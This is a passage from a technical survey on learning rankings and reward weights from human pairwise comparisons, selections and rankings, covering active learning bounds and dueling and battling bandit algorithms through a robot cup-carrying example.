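The errors add up across the circles. If every circle is accurate to within ε, the final error is at most 5ε(d − 1), and the probability of failure is at most δ(d − 1). With five features and an error-free respondent, keeping the overall error within 0.05 (about 3°) requires an error of at most 0.0025 on each of four circles. That takes 11 answers per circle, or 44 in all.

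The total is of order d(log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)), plus a term of order d log d because each circle has to be more accurate as d grows. This extra term matters only when there are many features. No method can do much better, because specifying a direction to within ε takes about d log(1/ε) bits, even when every answer is correct.

In their simulations with 25 and 50 dimensions and 10% wrong answers, dimension coupling had roughly one hundredth the error of three standard methods with the same number of queries. They left out a fourth method, which discards inconsistent weights, because it did so badly with even a little noise. The simulated respondents made errors at exactly the rate the algorithm assumed.

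### Ranking a fixed list

Dimension coupling generates its own queries, but often the options are a fixed list, such as 100 recorded motions, and the task is to learn how a person would rank them. Sorting 100 arbitrary items takes at least 525 comparisons in the worst case, because there are 100! possible orders and each comparison has only two outcomes.

Jamieson and Nowak (2011), in *Active Ranking using Pairwise Comparisons*, show that far fewer comparisons are enough if the items have known positions in a space of d dimensions and the person prefers whichever item is closer to some ideal point. They add that this model includes rankings by a weighted sum, which result when the ideal point is very far away in one direction. Each comparison shows which side of a hyperplane (a line in two dimensions) the ideal point is on. For 100 items in two dimensions, these lines divide the plane into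 about 12 million cells, each with its own ranking, and identifying one cell takes only about 24 bits.

Their algorithm adds the items one at a time in random order and requests a comparison only if the earlier answers and the known positions do not already settle the result. As the cell that contains the ideal point shrinks, fewer of the new dividing lines cross it. Once k items are in place, the chance that a given comparison with the next item is still open is roughly proportional to d/k². Each new item has k such comparisons, so it needs about d/k new answers on average, and the total grows like d log n for n items. In simulations with 100 items and up to 100 dimensions, the algorithm never used more than twice the theoretical minimum number of comparisons.

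Random comparisons do much worse. To determine the ranking, they must include every pair whose dividing line borders the correct cell, and there are at least d such pairs. With 100 items in two dimensions, even a 50% chance of including them all requires about 3,500 of the 4,950 possible pairs. In ten dimensions, it requires over 90% of the possible pairs.

The d log n result is an average over all possible rankings. Jamieson and Nowak describe arrangements of items in the plane for which some rankings need at least n − 1 comparisons, because the cell for such a ranking has that many sides.

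They also point out that repeating a query does not help if the respondent makes the same mistake every time, which is a natural assumption for a single person. Instead, they have the learner check whether i beats j by asking about several items k that probably fall between them and counting how often the person prefers i to k and k to j. This gives an approximately correct ranking with on the order of d log² n comparisons. It cannot give an exact one, because no items fall between two neighbours in the ranking.

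In a test on human judgements of how similar 100 sounds were, the algorithm used a two-dimensional model and 14.5% of the pairs, and got 31% of all the pairs wrong. The two-dimensional model fitted to all the data still got 23% wrong, so most of the error came from assuming that two dimensions were enough.

### Combining comparisons with labels

A robot cannot learn from comparisons alone whether any of its motions are good enough, because adding a constant to every return leaves the comparisons unchanged. Someone has to label some motions "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and the classification boundary then no longer passes through the origin.

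With labels alone, this can take a great many queries. *On the Sample Complexity of Active Learning with Membership Queries* (Wang and Dughmi, 2026) gives a simple example in which n points lie on a curve that bends one way, like an arc of a circle. A straight line can separate any single point from the others, so the learner has to ask about every point, because even if the first n − 1 labels are all negative, the last point could still be positive.

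Kane, Lovett and colleagues (2017), in *Active classification with comparison queries*, let the learner ask both kinds of question: whether the person likes an option, and which of two options they like more. For points in a plane they give a short algorithm:

1. Pick 30 unlabelled points at random and ask for their labels.
2. Use comparisons to find the positive point closest to the boundary, q.
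3. Draw the outline of the positive points (their convex hull). From q, two of its edges lead to neighbours p and r, which are at least as far from the boundary as q is.
4. Label everything in the wedge between those two edges positive. Moving from q towards p or r never leads closer to the boundary, so this is always correct.
5. Do the same for the negative points, and repeat with whatever is still unlabelled.

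Each pass takes at most 60 queries and has at least a 50% chance of settling half of the remaining points, so the number of queries grows like log n instead of n.

This result depends on the inference dimension, the smallest number k such that, in any set of k points, at least one point's label can be determined from the answers to all the questions about the others. For thresholds on a line it is 3. Among any three points, either all have the same label, and the outer two determine the label of the middle one, or the middle one shares a label with one of its neighbours and determines that neighbour's label. For half-planes with comparisons it is 5. Kane and colleagues prove that if the inference dimension k is finite, on the order of k log k log n queries are enough to label n points, and that some sets of k points need a number of queries proportional to k.

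With three or more features, however, the inference dimension is infinite. Some sets of n points have n + 1 possible boundaries that all put the points in the same order. One of these boundaries cuts off no point, and each of the others cuts off a different single point. Comparisons cannot distinguish these boundaries, so the learner again has to ask for nearly every label.

Such sets are contrived, and several conditions rule them out, such as requiring every point to lie at least some minimum distance from the boundary or to be describable in a limited number of bits. In *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers*, Hopkins, Kane and Lovett (2020) instead assume that the points come from a log-concave distribution, a family that includes the Gaussian. They show that a learner using labels and well-chosen comparisons then needs only about d log(1/ε) queries. They also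 prove that a learner that lacks comparisons, or that cannot choose its queries, does not reach a logarithmic rate even when the points are spread evenly through a ball.

### Feature differences that a robot cannot produce

Chen and colleagues' guarantee assumes that the learner can query any feature difference, but a robot can only show motions it can perform. With only the three cup paths, even an error-free ranking leaves a 45° range of possible directions, and asking about the same paths again does not narrow it.

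Choosing from a fixed pool is a severe restriction when the boundary has an offset. According to Wang and Dughmi, learning a half-plane takes on the order of 1/ε labels from a pool, but only log(1/ε) when the learner can invent its own points. The contrast also holds for well-behaved data. *Active Learning of General Halfspaces* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Ma, 2025) proves that with Gaussian points, choosing which points in a pool to label saves almost no labels over choosing them at random, unless the pool is exponentially large in the number of features.

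Comparisons avoid most of this difficulty because their boundary passes through the origin. For that case, Diakonikolas and colleagues cite earlier proofs that about d log(1/ε) labels from a pool are enough when the points follow a Gaussian or similar distribution. A robot with a large and varied library of motions may therefore lose little by being unable to invent queries. But the condition applies to the feature *differences*, which can be far from Gaussian. If an arm can only go faster by passing closer to obstacles, speed and clearance always trade off in much the same way, so the differences cluster around a single direction. Methods such as volume removal and information gain choose the best query from the available motions, but they cannot supply a direction missing from those motions' differences.

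Even a feasible query may make little sense to a person. Kane and colleagues cite 1992 experiments by Lang and Baum in which learners that could ask about arbitrary points did poorly, possibly because many of the examples they invented looked like noise to the people labeling them.

In theory, a robot can sometimes get around its limits by scaling the query down. Query 4 in the bisection required comparing A with a path 2.41 times as fast as B. If the arm cannot move that fast, it can instead show B alongside a slow path with a clearance of 0.41. The feature difference is shorter but points in the same direction, so the answer is just as informative if the respondent never errs or errs equally often on every query.

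### Errors on close pairs

Real respondents are unlikely to err equally often on every query. In the Bradley-Terry model, the chance of a wrong answer is 1/(1 + exp(|w·x|)), so it rises towards one half as the two returns approach each other. It is 40% for the full-sized version of query 4 and 46% for the scaled-down version.

Wrong answers tend to become more likely as bisection proceeds, because each query is chosen to fall in the middle of the remaining uncertainty and so tends to be closer to the truth than the last. If all seven queries in the first table had feature differences of length 1, the chances of a wrong answer would be 33%, 11%, 27%, 46%, 43%, 48% and 49%. For the majority of answers to be right with 95% probability, the person would have to answer query 4 about 430 times and query 6 about 2,900 times.

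Bringing the boundary twice as close to the true direction halves |w·x|, which roughly quadruples the number of answers needed to detect the tendency. When feature differences have limited length, the total number of answers therefore grows like 1/ε² instead of log(1/ε). Active querying can still avoid many wasted queries, but it no longer gives an exponential gain in accuracy.

Kane and colleagues left noise of this kind as an open problem. Hopkins, Kane and colleagues (2020) addressed it for two kinds of error in *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries*. If the chance of an error stays below a fixed limit under one half, the number of queries still grows only with powers of log(1/ε), even for boundaries with an offset. They prove that no method can achieve this in general if the chance of an error approaches one half near the boundary. For errors that follow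 the Bradley-Terry model, their lower bound for half-planes is of order 1/ε. This bound covers boundaries with an offset, so it does not apply directly to pure comparisons, but the answer counts for queries 4 and 6 show the same slowdown without an offset.

A longer feature difference is therefore more useful, though the error-free theory ignores length. Making the difference in query 6 a hundred times as long would cut the error from 48% to 0.2%. A robot can lengthen the difference only so much, because its speed and its distance from obstacles both have a maximum.

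If the aim is to choose a good motion, errors on close pairs do less harm than you would expect from these numbers. Suppose the learner learns the weights (1, 1.87) and the robot must choose between path A and a path with a speed of 1.9 and no clearance. It will choose the fast path, whose true return is 1.9, over A, whose true return is 2. The person loses only 0.1 in return, and with a difference that small they would pick the worse path themselves 48% of the time.

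## Bandit problems with pairwise comparisons

In each round of a dueling bandit problem, the learner tries two of the K options, or the same one twice. It aims to lose as little as possible while working out which option is best.

The preference matrix lists the probability that each option beats each of the others. For the three cup paths, the Bradley-Terry model gives the path in each row these chances of beating the path in each column:

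| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.731 | 0.881 |
| B | 0.269 | 0.5 | 0.731 |
| C | 0.119 | 0.269 | 0.5 |

The learner starts without any of these numbers. Most dueling bandit algorithms do not assume the Bradley-Terry formula, so each pair can have its own probability, as long as A's chance of beating B and B's chance of beating A add up to 1. A list of 100 recorded motions then has 4,950 unknown probabilities.

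### Average, strong and weak regret

An option's gap is the best option's chance of beating it, minus one half. B's gap is 0.231 and C's is 0.381. The regret described earlier is called average regret, because it is the mean of the two options' gaps. Strong regret counts only the larger gap, and weak regret only the smaller one:

| Comparison | Average | Strong | Weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| A with A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
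| A with B | 0.116 | 0.231 | 0 |
| A with C | 0.190 | 0.381 | 0 |
| B with C | 0.306 | 0.381 | 0.231 |

Weak regret suits a robot that proposes two paths and then carries out the better one. Comparing the best option, A, with B adds no weak regret, so the learner can keep collecting information forever. Strong regret suits cases where the person has to experience both options, as in exoskeleton tuning, where the wearer walks with each setting. Most theorems use average regret. To keep it low, the learner must eventually compare A almost only with itself, which provides no information.

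### What "best" means when preferences form a cycle

Path A is a Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other option more than half the time. The Bradley-Terry model always has one unless the top scores are tied, but answers pooled from several people may not have one. Stanford's course slides *Machine Learning from Human Preferences* illustrate this with three groups that rank pizza toppings in different orders.

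The same thing can happen with the cup. Suppose three people in a household answer without making mistakes. The first gives 40% of the answers and ranks the paths A, B, C, the second gives 35% and ranks them B, C, A, and the third gives 25% and ranks them C, A, B. A then beats B in 65% of answers, B beats C in 75%, and C beats A in 60%, so no path beats both of the others.

A Copeland winner is an option that beats the most other options. Each path beats exactly one other, so all three tie. The Borda winner has the highest average chance of beating the others. The averages are 0.525 for A, 0.55 for B and 0.425 for C, so B wins, mostly because of its large margin over C.

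The von Neumann winner is a random mixture of options that has at least an even chance of beating any single option. Such a mixture always exists. Here it picks A half the time, B 20% of the time and C 30% of the time. Against B, for example, it wins with probability 0.5×0.65 + 0.2×0.5 + 0.3×0.25 = 0.5, and the result is the same against A and C. It picks B least often, even though B is the Borda winner.

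The Borda winner can also differ from the Condorcet winner when one exists. *Replicable Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Saha and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which option 1 beats option 2 with probability 0.55 and option 3 with probability 0.80, while option 2 beats option 3 with probability 0.95. Option 1 is the Condorcet winner because it beats both of the others more than half the time, but option 2 is the Borda winner because its average probability of winning is 0.70, compared with 0.675 for option 1. If option 3 were removed, option 1 would have the higher average.

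Zoghi, Whiteson and colleagues (2013), in *Relative Upper Confidence Bound for the K-Armed Dueling Bandit Problem*, argue for the Condorcet winner because users offered both it and the Borda winner would choose it. They add that an ordinary bandit algorithm can find the Borda winner if pulling an arm means comparing that option with a random other one, with a reward of 1 for a win. The rest of this section assumes a Condorcet winner unless it mentions another kind.

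### A confidence-bound algorithm

Zoghi and colleagues' algorithm, RUCB, estimates each win probability optimistically. It takes the observed win rate and adds a bonus of √(α ln t / n), where t is the round, n is the number of times the learner has compared that pair, and α is a constant above one half. Suppose that after 100 rounds A has beaten B 29 times out of 40, A has beaten C 26 times out of 30, and B has beaten C 22 times out of 30. With α = 0.6, the optimistic estimates in round 101 are:

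| | Observed win rate | Bonus | Optimistic estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 0.725 | 0.263 | 0.988 |
| B over A | 0.275 | 0.263 | 0.538 |
| A over C | 0.867 | 0.304 | 1.171 |
| C over A | 0.133 | 0.304 | 0.437 |
| B over C | 0.733 | 0.304 | 1.037 |
| C over B | 0.267 | 0.304 | 0.571 |

The algorithm then takes three steps:

1. Choose a champion at random from the options whose optimistic estimates are all at least 0.5. A and B qualify. C does not, because even its optimistic estimate against A is below 0.5.
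2. Choose the opponent with the highest optimistic estimate against the champion, counting the champion's own chance against itself as exactly 0.5. If the champion is A, the opponent is B (0.538). If it is B, the opponent is A (0.988).
3. Compare the two and update the record.

Either way, the learner compares A with B. If A keeps winning 72.5% of the time, B's optimistic estimate falls below 0.5 after 17 more comparisons, and the learner starts comparing A with itself. But the bonus grows slowly with t, so B and C both get further chances, with C's next one at around round 830.

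As a result, the number of comparisons between A and a worse option stays near α ln t divided by the square of that option's gap. Over a million rounds, that is about 155 comparisons with B and 57 with C. The average regret from these totals about 29, plus a little for early comparisons of B with C. Always comparing B with C would give a total of 306,000.

Busa-Fekete and colleagues give RUCB's regret bound as order K² + K log T after T rounds, with constants that depend on the gaps. The bound holds at every round and requires only a Condorcet winner. Earlier algorithms needed T as an input and stronger assumptions about the preference matrix. Beat the Mean, for example, has a bound that grows with the seventh power of γ, which measures how far the matrix departs from a strict form of transitivity. Zoghi and colleagues report that γ was 47.3 in a test with 64 search engine rankers, which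 multiplies the bound by about 500 billion.

### A sampling algorithm

Wu and Liu (2016), in *Double Thompson Sampling for Dueling Bandits*, replace much of this optimism with random draws. Their learner keeps a probability distribution over each entry of the preference matrix. After 29 wins and 11 losses for A against B, it is the beta distribution with parameters 30 and 12, which has its peak at 0.725. Each round goes as follows:

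1. Use RUCB's optimistic estimates to count how many others each option might beat, and keep the options with the highest count. A and B might each beat two others and C might beat one, so A and B stay.
2. Draw a random win probability for every pair from its distribution. The first option is the remaining one that beats the most others in this draw.
3. Draw new probabilities of beating the first option. The second option is the one with the highest draw, again counting the first option's chance against itself as 0.5. The learner leaves out any option that it is already confident beats the first.

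With the record above, B comes out ahead of A in only 0.2% of draws. The learner therefore compares A with itself more than 99% of the time, whereas RUCB would compare A with B for another 17 rounds. If A had won only 6 of 10 comparisons with B, B would come out ahead in 27% of draws, and the learner would often compare the two again.

Wu and Liu use an extreme case to explain why the first step is necessary. Option 1 beats every other option with probability 0.501. Option 2 loses narrowly to option 1 and always beats the rest. In a random draw, option 1 beats only about half of the others, so without the first step, a learner with enough options would put option 2 first for a very long time. The first step removes option 2 once enough comparisons have shown that it loses to option 1.

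Double Thompson Sampling also works when there is only a Copeland winner, with regret of order K² log T. With a Condorcet winner, the bound improves to K log T + K² log log T. In Wu and Liu's experiments on synthetic and real data, the method had lower regret than earlier algorithms. Dueling Posterior Sampling extends the idea of two independent draws to reinforcement learning.

### The lower bound, and an algorithm that reaches it

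Regret that grows like ln T is the best possible. To rule out B permanently, the learner needs evidence that B is worse than A, and the amount needed grows like ln T. Ruling out an option with a small gap Δ takes on the order of ln T/Δ² comparisons. Each comparison adds about Δ to the regret, so the option contributes regret of order ln T/Δ. Summing over all the options except the best gives the lower bound.

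*Regret Lower Bound and Optimal Algorithm in Dueling Bandit Problem* (2015) derives the exact constant in the regret lower bound for long runs. For the cup paths, the bound is about 1.6 ln T, or 22 after a million rounds. The paper's RMED2 algorithm approached this bound in simulations, including one with cyclic preferences among the options below the best.

*Versatile Dueling Bandits* (Saha and Gaillard, 2022) gave the first guarantee of the right order in both K and the gaps for every preference matrix with a Condorcet winner. RUCB's earlier bound, for example, contains one over the square of the smallest gap. The 2022 method runs two ordinary bandit algorithms against each other. Each algorithm picks one of the two options to compare and has a loss of 1 when its option loses.

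The dueling bandit's regret then equals the average of the two players' regrets. Suppose the first player picks B and the second picks C. One of them must lose, so their losses add up to 1. If the first player had picked A instead of B, its expected loss against C would have been 0.119. If the second had picked A instead of C, its expected loss against B would have been 0.269. Their regrets therefore add up to 1 − (0.119 + 0.269) = 0.612, and the average is 0.306, which matches the regret table.

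Each player faces an opponent who is also learning, so an option's chance of winning changes over time. Standard bandit algorithms assume that these chances are fixed, so Saha and Gaillard use an algorithm by Zimmert and Seldin that does not. Each player adds up each option's estimated losses and picks options with lower totals more often. A player sees a loss only for the option it picked, so it divides that loss by the probability of picking that option, which makes the estimates correct on average.

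If an adversary chooses a new preference matrix in every round, Versatile-DB's regret against the best single option in hindsight is at most about 4√(KT). If the matrix stays fixed and has a Condorcet winner, the algorithm's regret is of order log T/Δ summed over the other options, which matches the lower bound. Neither result requires specifying in advance which case applies.

For the cup paths after a million rounds, the two guarantees are about 6,900 and 540. Even the smaller one is 24 times the long-run limit of 22, so a guarantee can match the lower bound's order and still have a much larger constant.

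If an adversary changes some of the answers, the bound rises by twice the total amount of corruption. Saha and Gaillard tested this by flipping 20% or 40% of the simulated answers at random, and Versatile-DB had lower regret than RUCB, RMED and Double Thompson Sampling. But random flips are a mild test, because they shrink the gaps between options (to a fifth of their size when 40% of answers are flipped) without changing the order of the options.

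### Finding the best option or a full ranking

A learner with low regret soon stops comparing B with C, so it may never learn which is better. If people only watch recorded clips, a poor motion does no harm beyond the time it takes to watch. The goal is then to use few queries, and the learner can compare whichever pair is most useful.

A method for finding the best option can also keep regret low if the learner knows the number of rounds, T. The learner runs the method until the chance of a wrong choice is at most 1/T, then compares the chosen option with itself for the remaining rounds. A wrong choice could increase the regret by as much as T, but its probability is at most 1/T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected regret.

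The number of comparisons needed depends on the structure of the preference matrix. Strong stochastic transitivity requires that if i is better than j and j is better than k, then i's margin over k is at least as large as both i's margin over j and j's margin over k. The stochastic triangle inequality requires that i's margin over k be no larger than the sum of the other two margins. The cup paths satisfy both conditions, because A's margin over C is 0.381 and the other two margins are 0.231 each.

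Busa-Fekete and colleagues review the case where the learner may return a slightly wrong answer. With strong transitivity alone, finding a nearly best option takes a number of comparisons proportional to K, but finding a nearly correct ranking can take a number proportional to K². In the hard case, every pair but one is evenly matched, and the learner has to search all the pairs to find the exception. If the triangle inequality also holds, such a ranking takes only slightly more than K log K comparisons.

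Assuming a specific formula such as Bradley-Terry helps surprisingly little. *Active Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons and when Parametric Assumptions Don't Help* (Heckel, Shah and colleagues, 2016) studies an algorithm that assumes nothing about the matrix of win probabilities. It sorts options by Borda score into groups, which can be single ranks or just the top few options and the rest. In each round, it compares every option it has not yet placed with another option chosen at random. It places an option in a group once the option's win rate is clearly above or below those of the options outside that group.

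Heckel and colleagues prove that if every win probability is bounded away from 0 and 1, an algorithm that knows the Bradley-Terry or Thurstone formula can improve on theirs by at most a logarithmic factor. Assuming the wrong formula can also do harm, so the assumption is often not worth making when respondents are noisy.

The exception is a respondent who rarely makes mistakes. With 100 options and no errors, neighbouring Borda scores differ by 1/99, and telling them apart using random opponents takes on the order of 10,000 comparisons per option. Merge sort would rank the whole list with at most 573 comparisons in total.

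This result applies to models that give each option a separate score. When the score is instead a weighted sum of known features, comparing two options also provides information about others, as in Jamieson and Nowak's ranking method. This can reduce the number of comparisons needed by far more than a logarithmic factor.

### Options that share features

A robot may have thousands of possible motions, so a regret bound that grows with K is useless. Linear dueling bandits assume that the return is a weighted sum of features and that answers follow the Bradley-Terry model. In the contextual version, the available options can also change from round to round, for example when someone moves the vase.

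These papers usually measure regret in units of return. Comparing B with C then gives a regret of 2 − (1 + 0)/2 = 1.5, because the best return is 2.

A standard algorithm is Saha's MaxInP (2021), which *Conservative Dueling Bandits* (Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee, 2026) describes and builds on. In each round, the learner fits the weights by maximum likelihood and discards any option that is clearly worse than another. From those that remain, it compares the two whose difference in return is most uncertain.

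The uncertainty depends on which feature differences the learner has already seen. Suppose it has compared A with B ten times and made no other comparisons, so the only difference it has seen is (−1, 1). With a standard setting, its uncertainty score is 0.31 for the pair A and B, but 0.72 for a pair of C and either A or B. It would therefore include C in the next comparison, unless it had already discarded C.

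With d features, the regret of MaxInP is of order d√T, regardless of the number of options. It grows faster than log T because the bound covers cases where some options are almost as good as the best. The bound also contains a factor that can be enormous, but two papers from 2026 largely remove it.

### When one option is far better

The factor is one over the smallest slope of the logistic curve. The slope is 0.25 when two returns are equal and falls roughly exponentially as the difference between them grows. If returns range from −5 to 5, the largest difference is 10 and the factor is about 22,000. With five features, and ignoring other constants, the regret bound would exceed the worst possible regret for about the first 120 million rounds.

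*Saturation-Insensitive Dueling Bandits with General Function Approximation* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) explains where the factor comes from. If one path's return is 5 higher than another's, the respondent picks the worse path about once in 150 comparisons, and if it is 10 higher, about once in 22,000. A learner that sees the better path win 50 times in a row can barely tell these cases apart. A longer feature difference helped in query 6 of the classification example because the two returns were nearly equal, but lengthening it stops helping once the answer is almost certain.

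However, a good learner soon stops making such lopsided comparisons and mostly compares options that are all close to the best, where the curve is steep. *On the Complexity of Preference-Based Bandits* (Ben Yahmed, Abeille and Calauzènes, 2026) uses this to remove the factor from the main term of the regret. The result covers general classes of reward functions as well as weighted sums.

The GINOP algorithm keeps every reward function that fits the answers nearly as well as the best one. It then chooses the pair with the largest sum of the two estimated returns and the range of differences in return that these functions allow. If the estimated returns of the cup paths are correct, comparing A with itself scores 2 + 2 + 0 = 4, and comparing A with B scores 2 + 1 plus the range. GINOP therefore chooses to compare A with B rather than with itself when the range is greater than 1.

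Zhang and colleagues address the contextual version with an algorithm called SI-CDB. It first picks the option with the highest estimated return, then an opponent that either has a high estimate itself or might be much better than its estimate. In the cup example, it would pick B as the opponent, rather than a second copy of A, as long as some plausible reward function puts A less than 0.5 ahead of B.

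Ben Yahmed and colleagues conclude that learning from preferences is as statistically efficient as learning from direct rewards, which is true of the main term in the long run. In both papers, the exponential factor remains in a smaller term, which comes from the early rounds when the learner still makes large errors. A learner that gets only a few dozen answers from a person never gets past those rounds. Both guarantees also assume that the Bradley-Terry model is correct, and both algorithms search over every plausible reward function, which is hard to do exactly when the reward function is a neural network.

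### Getting the same comparisons twice

Because an algorithm chooses each comparison based on earlier noisy answers, running it again on the same person can produce a quite different dataset. Low-regret algorithms are especially prone to this because they mostly compare options of similar quality, for which the answers are nearly random. In *Replicable Dueling Bandits*, Deb, Saha and colleagues call an algorithm ρ-replicable if two runs with the same random seed but fresh answers make exactly the same comparisons in every round with probability at least 1 − ρ.

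They do this by rounding every estimate to a grid whose position is random but the same in both runs. If the grid points are 0.1 apart, win rate estimates of 0.71 in one run and 0.73 in the other round to different values only 20% of the time. After rounding, both runs usually eliminate the same options.

Under strong transitivity, the regret bound is larger than the usual one by a factor of about K²/ρ², which is 10,000 for ten options and ρ = 0.1. Under a weaker form of transitivity, the factor is at least K⁴/ρ², or a million for the same values. The best option may then not have the highest average win probability, as in the example with win probabilities of 0.55, 0.80 and 0.95, so the algorithm can safely eliminate only one option at a time. Deb, Saha and colleagues leave open whether K²/ρ² is achievable in this case.

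### Staying close to a trusted baseline

Exploration can also show a person two bad options in a row. Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee require the learner to perform almost as well as an existing policy that people already accept. They score each option by its chance of beating the best one, which gives A 0.5, B 0.269 and C 0.119. At every point, the scores of the better option in each pair so far must add up to at least 1 − α times the total the existing policy would have scored.

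Suppose B is the baseline and α = 0.1, so the learner must average at least 0.242 per round. Comparing C with itself falls short of this by 0.123, while any pair that contains B exceeds it by at least 0.027. At that minimum surplus, the learner needs five rounds with B before it can compare C with itself.

In ordinary bandits, a learner that cannot explore further without risking a violation of its performance constraint plays the baseline and still observes a reward. In a dueling bandit, comparing the baseline with itself provides no information, so *Conservative Dueling Bandits* pairs the baseline with whichever promising option the learner would learn most from. With linear returns, Deb, Ghavamzadeh and Banerjee prove that this strategy satisfies the constraint with high probability and increases regret by an amount that does not grow with the number of rounds T.

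They also show why the scores must be relative. An earlier safety test for ordinary bandits adds up estimated returns, but a constant added to every return cannot be determined from comparisons. Using the test unchanged with comparisons can keep the learner on the baseline indefinitely, so regret grows in proportion to T.

The constraint is not enough to make a physical robot safe, because it counts only the better option in each pair. A robot could carry the cup safely along path A, then knock over the vase on its second attempt, and still satisfy the constraint. A robot that performs both motions would need a limit on the worse one.

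## Bandit problems with selections and rankings

Someone who can choose between two motions can usually also pick the best of ten or rank their five favourites. In a battling bandit problem, which some papers call a multi-dueling bandit problem, the learner shows k of n options in each round and sees either the winner or the top m in order. A dueling bandit problem is the case where k = 2.

Versions of the problem differ in which sets the learner may show. The 2021 journal version of *Preference-based Online Learning with Dueling Bandits*, by Bengs, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, lists sets of exactly k options, sets of up to k, and either of these plus single options. A learner commits to A by showing it alone, just as a dueling bandit learner does so by comparing A with itself. Bengs and colleagues also consider respondents who report every pairwise preference in the set, but ten options make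 45 pairs, so a winner or a short ranking is more realistic.

### Seeing the winner and seeing the top m

*PAC Battling Bandits in the Plackett-Luce Model* (Saha and Gopalan, 2018) studies how many rounds a learner needs to find a nearly best option among n options when the answers follow the Plackett-Luce model. An option is nearly best if its chance of beating the true best is more than 1/2 − ε, and the learner may fail with probability at most δ. In the worst case, a learner that sees only each round's winner needs on the order of (n/ε²) ln(1/δ) rounds, however many options it shows at once. If it sees the top m in order, the lower bound is m times smaller.

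In the worst case, one option is slightly better than the others, which are all equally good. When the difference is this small, the evidence an answer provides about each option is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the option's chance of winning. This product is 0.25 in a comparison of two options and 0.09 in a selection from ten. The selection tests five times as many options at once but provides only 0.36 times as much evidence about each, so the overall gain is 5 × 0.36 = 1.8. With larger sets, the gain approaches 2 but never exceeds it.

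A respondent who ranks the top five of ten options first picks the best of the ten, then the best of the remaining nine, then the best of the remaining eight, and so on. Each later pick provides nearly as much evidence as the first, so the ranking provides 4.8 times as much evidence as the first pick alone.

Saha and Gopalan's simplest algorithm, Trace-the-Best, works as follows:

1. Pick any option as champion and show it with k − 1 others, many times over.
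2. Find the option that won most often. If it beat the champion in more than a share 1/2 + ε/2 of the rounds that one of the two won, make it the new champion.
3. Swap the other options for new ones and repeat until every option has had a turn.

Step 2 gets a pairwise comparison from selections by ignoring the rounds that neither option won. If A wins 665 of 1,000 selections from the three cup paths and B wins 245, then A's share is 665/910 = 0.731, the same as in a direct comparison. This relies on the independence of irrelevant alternatives, so the estimate can be distorted by near-duplicates, which are more likely in a larger set.

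When the learner sees only winners, it shows each set (2k/ε²) ln(2n/δ) times. With rankings, it needs only 1/m as many rounds. Suppose there are 100 recorded motions, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05. A learner that shows ten at a time goes through 11 sets, and one that shows pairs goes through 99:

| Query | Maximum bits | Evidence about small differences (comparison = 1) | Rounds guaranteed to be enough |
|---|---|---|---|
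| Comparison | 1 | 1 | 328,000 |
| Selection from 10 | 3.3 | 1.8 | 182,000 |
| Top 5 of 10 | 14.9 | 8.7 | 36,500 |

People can't be expected to answer 36,500 ranking queries, but a typical problem should need far fewer than these guarantees, so the ratios are more useful than the totals. Two refinements reduce the logarithmic factor. Divide-and-Battle splits the options into groups of k, keeps each group's winner and repeats, which replaces ln(n/δ) with ln(k/δ). If the learner may also show smaller sets, Halving-Battle discards the worse half of each group and reaches the lower bound of order (n/ε²) ln(1/δ). Saha and Gopalan conjecture that the ln k term is unavoidable when every set must have exactly k options and δ is not very small. If so, selecting from larger sets would take slightly *more* rounds, at least in order of magnitude.

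### Where the extra bits go

A selection from ten options can carry 3.3 times as many bits as a comparison but provides only 1.8 times as much evidence here. When the ten options are almost equally good, the respondent's noise causes nearly all of the uncertainty about the answer, so the answer reveals little about the options. Saha and Gopalan offer the rough explanation that a winner carries about ln k bits, not much more than a comparison does. But ln k grows with k and their lower bound does not, so noise must explain the remaining difference.

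If the respondent never errs, the contrast between selections and rankings reverses. Finding the best of 100 motions then takes 99 comparisons but only 11 selections from sets of ten, because each selection eliminates nine options. A top-five ranking also eliminates at most nine, so rankings would also take 11 queries. Larger sets therefore help most when the options differ clearly, and longer rankings help most when the options are close. A real list probably contains some motions that anyone would reject at once and a few that are hard to separate.

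Robot experiments pose a different problem, because the options share features and the learner estimates the weights of those features. *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences* (2019) compared rankings and selections over 25 queries in a driving simulation and a lunar lander. Learning from a full ranking of three options worked as well as learning from the best of five. The most information one answer can carry is similar for the two, at 2.6 bits for the ranking and 2.3 bits for the selection.

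### Keeping regret low

The same contrast holds for regret. *Combinatorial Bandits with Relative Feedback* (Saha and Gopalan, 2019) defines regret as the average shortfall in strength of the options the learner shows, where strength is the exponentiated return in the Plackett-Luce model. In the hard case, the unavoidable regret grows like n ln T, regardless of k, when the learner sees only winners, and like (n/m) ln T when it sees the top m options in order. The proof adds up the evidence from the successive picks in a ranking and shows that the total is at most m times the limit for a single winner.

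MaxMin-UCB extends RUCB's optimistic estimates to sets. It starts with an option that might be the best, then repeatedly adds the option with the strongest optimistic estimates against those already chosen. It stops at m + 1 options, because a top-m ranking of m + 1 options already orders all of them. When the feedback is only the winner (m = 1), it therefore shows pairs, even if sets of 40 are allowed, and its regret still has the best possible order. Once its estimates identify the best option with enough confidence, it shows that option alone. In simulations with 50 options and sets of up to 40, regret fell as m increased.

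A robot might instead have to offer a menu of exactly k motions every time and aim to offer the k best. If the person ranks the whole menu, the best possible regret is of order (n − k)/(kΔ) × ln T, where Δ is the difference in strength between the kth and (k + 1)th best motions. With 100 motions, (n − k)/k is 19 for a menu of five and 9 for a menu of ten. But the menu of ten is not necessarily easier to learn, because the tenth and eleventh best motions may be much closer in strength than the fifth and sixth.

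### Filling the slots with copies

*Best-of-Both-Worlds Multi-Dueling Bandits* (Akash, Gajane and Singh, 2026) reduces the winner-only problem to the dueling one. In its method, MetaDueling, an ordinary dueling bandit algorithm chooses two options, and the learner fills half of the k slots with copies of each. If k is odd, a coin toss decides which option gets the extra slot. The learner then reports the winning option to the algorithm.

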